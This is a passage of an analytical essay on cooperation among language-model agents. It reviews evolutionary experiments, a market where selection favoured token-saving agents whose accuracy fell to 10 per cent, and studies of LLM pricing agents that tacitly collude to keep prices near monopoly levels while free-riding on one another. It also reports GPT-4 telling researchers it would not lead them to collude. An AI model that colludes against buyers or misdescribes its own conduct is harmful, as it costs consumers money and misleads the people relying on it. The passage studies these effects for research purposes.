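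Studies of smaller encounters have been more encouraging. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a bias towards cooperation survived selection among 12 agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 agents built on GPT-4o whose instructions mutated and spread for 100 generations. Cooperation lasted throughout, though its stability depended on the language of the instructions and on which agents were connected. These results are compatible with the collapse in groups of 64, because a player in a two-person game can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate with it, while a player who stops contributing to a large group hurts everybody.

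A trend in any of these populations may come from how new variants arise rather than from selection. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which the recipient of a gift gets twice what the donor gives up. The six best performers survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after seeing those of the survivors. Over ten generations, giving increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. Where giving increased, the group grew richer because each gift was doubled. But perhaps Claude tended to write a more generous strategy each time it revised one, in which case giving might have increased without any selection.

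Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, dealt with this problem by adding a population without selection. Their experiment did not involve cooperation, but it shows what selection can do to language models. Twenty agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their instructions, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. When an agent ran out of money, the experimenters replaced it with one whose instructions were rewritten from a successful agent's. They gave the agents no feedback and never told them how the market paid, so no agent could learn or scheme.

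In one market, agents earned 100 per answer and paid a fine of 500 for each mistake. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In another, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid 1 for each token, or fragment of a word, they produced. A typical agent initially used 309 tokens, so it lost 209 a round and would have used up its starting balance of 1,000 in the fifth round. Selection cut the average to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell to 10 per cent. In the population without selection, accuracy drifted up from 38 to 67 per cent, although the change was not statistically significant. The fall in accuracy therefore came from selection, not from the rewriting.

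The surviving agents in the second market gained by saving tokens, but anyone who relied on their answers would have lost out. Boudry had argued against Hendrycks that people domesticate AI systems by choosing which ones to keep. In this market, the cheapest agents survived, and accuracy fell because it wasn't rewarded. A norm of fair dealing could disappear in the same way if following it costs money and customers can't see whether an agent follows it.

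### Sellers who keep prices high

In most of these games, only the players gain or lose, but firms' prices also affect buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two language-model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself, but the agents could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, price wars or the competitor being a machine.

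Each unit costs 1 to make. Both sellers would charge 1.47 in the single-period Nash equilibrium, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. In 42 runs with GPT-4, split evenly between two versions of the instructions, the agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Under the version that emphasised profit, their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. The other version, which pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices, though they were still above 1.47. A test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the version that emphasised profit, produced an average price of 1.79.

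These sellers were cooperating in the sense used throughout this report, since both did better than if they had competed. The formula that represented the buyers can be used to calculate their surplus, which is the difference between the most they would have been willing to pay and what they paid.

| | Price | Sales per 100 potential buyers | Sellers' combined profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
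| **Full competition** | 1.47 | 94 | 45 | 72 |
| **Monopoly price** | 1.92 | 73 | 68 | 33 |

Moving from full competition to the monopoly price brings the sellers 23 and costs the buyers 39. The difference of 16 is the value of sales that no longer take place. The GPT-5.2 agents each earned about 27 per period, which is between the 22 they would earn under full competition and the 34 they would earn at the monopoly price.

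High prices can last for the same reason as cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both sellers charge 1.92, each earns 33.75 a period, but one can earn about 41 in a single period by cutting its price to 1.66. If the cut ends the high prices for good, each seller earns 22.29 in every later period. The formula for the threshold gives (41 − 33.75)/(41 − 22.29), or about 0.39, so a seller does better to keep its price up if it gives the next period at least 39 per cent of the weight of the present one.

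Fish and colleagues found evidence that the agents were avoiding price wars. Few of the agents' plans mentioned them, but nearly all of those that did were about avoiding one. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The agent then charged more, but it charged less when the new plan was to undercut the competitor. Agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival cut its price, which is consistent with a threat of retaliation.

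The source of this behaviour is less clear. Selection did not produce it, since both sellers stayed in the market whatever they earned. The agents learned within each run by trying out prices and taking notes. Their reluctance to start a price war may come from human writing about business, but Fish and colleagues could not trace it to anything in the training data. Algorithms can also arrive at high prices without human text. In earlier work by Calvano and colleagues, simple algorithms with no prior knowledge did so in a similar market after a long period of trial and error.

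Fish and colleagues tried to make agents care less about the future by telling them that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, but the average price barely changed (1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction). This isn't surprising if the threshold is 0.39, because an agent can prefer money sooner and still give the next period a weight of 0.9. A shopkeeper who wanted to avoid collusion might also be falsely reassured by asking the model about it, since GPT-4 answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

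Firms may use different models, so Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in the market and varied which models they used. He ran each of 11 combinations 20 times for 200 periods, with inexpensive versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. Four GPT sellers captured none of it, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, and their buyers paid much more as a result.

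Mixing the models did not reliably protect buyers. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the same models' single-model markets would suggest. But DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The other sellers slightly undercut Gemini and took its customers, and once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. The agents free-rode on one another while all of them gained at the buyers' expense, so a regulator who identified the firm that raised prices would often miss the one that gained most.

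The harm can also take other forms. Fish and colleagues found that when two agents bid for the same item in an auction, one version of the instructions led both to bid well below what the item was worth to them, so the seller lost. The agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) divided up a market with several products instead of competing on all of them. Some evidence also comes from real markets, though not about language models. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

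These results are awkward for anyone who holds that cooperation is good in itself. The sellers refrain from undercutting each other, respond to defection and do better together than apart, which is a success by the standards of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. We see what is wrong with it only when we count the buyers' losses.

### How to measure harm to outsiders

Experiments can test which patterns of behaviour arise among agents, how long they last and what displaces them. They can also test explanations for these patterns by removing selection, changing group size or altering an agent's plans. But showing that a pattern arises and lasts doesn't show that it is good, because restraint in price competition could arise and last just as well as restraint in harvesting a shared forest.

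Some experiments do include agents from outside the group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups allocated points for ten rounds. Even when moving was free, agents did not leave for a richer group on their own initiative, though many built on weaker models moved when the richer group invited them. But members of the other group also play the game and can respond. A more demanding test would include outsiders who can do nothing to the agents, like the people left out of Gauthier's agreement.

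The pricing market could be adapted for this. After each generation, researchers would replace the least profitable sellers in each population with altered copies of the most profitable. They would record the buyers' surplus in every period but would not use it to decide which sellers to replace. In a second set of populations, they would replace sellers at random, as in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, so that they could attribute any difference between the two sets to selection.

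The buyers' power would also vary. In one version they could only buy or refuse, and in another they could organise a boycott of any seller that charged too much. The sellers would know which version they were in, and in half of the runs they would also see how much the buyers had lost. If sellers kept prices low only when buyers could organise, they would be treating buyers well for profit, as Waser's argument predicts for agents that depend on others. If they also kept prices low at first for buyers who could not organise, but stopped after many generations, the models would have started with some restraint that selection then removed. If the restraint lasted, the researchers would want to know why, because sellers without it should have earned more.

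The results would have to report the sellers' gains and the buyers' losses separately, with the baseline for each. The monopoly price costs buyers 39 compared with full competition, but leaves them 33 better off than if there were no sellers. Gauthier's proviso uses the no-seller baseline, because it compares how people fare with how they would have fared in the agent's absence, so the high price might not violate it. Most competition authorities would use full competition as the baseline.

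Even with an agreed baseline, the judgement depends on how much weight the buyers' losses are given. If a unit of loss to a buyer matters as much as a unit of gain to a seller, the high price does more harm than good, by 39 to 23. If it matters half as much, the buyers' loss counts as 19.5 and the high price does more good than harm. The harm and the good are equal at a weight of about 0.59, and running the market for more generations would not show whether the right weight is above or below that.
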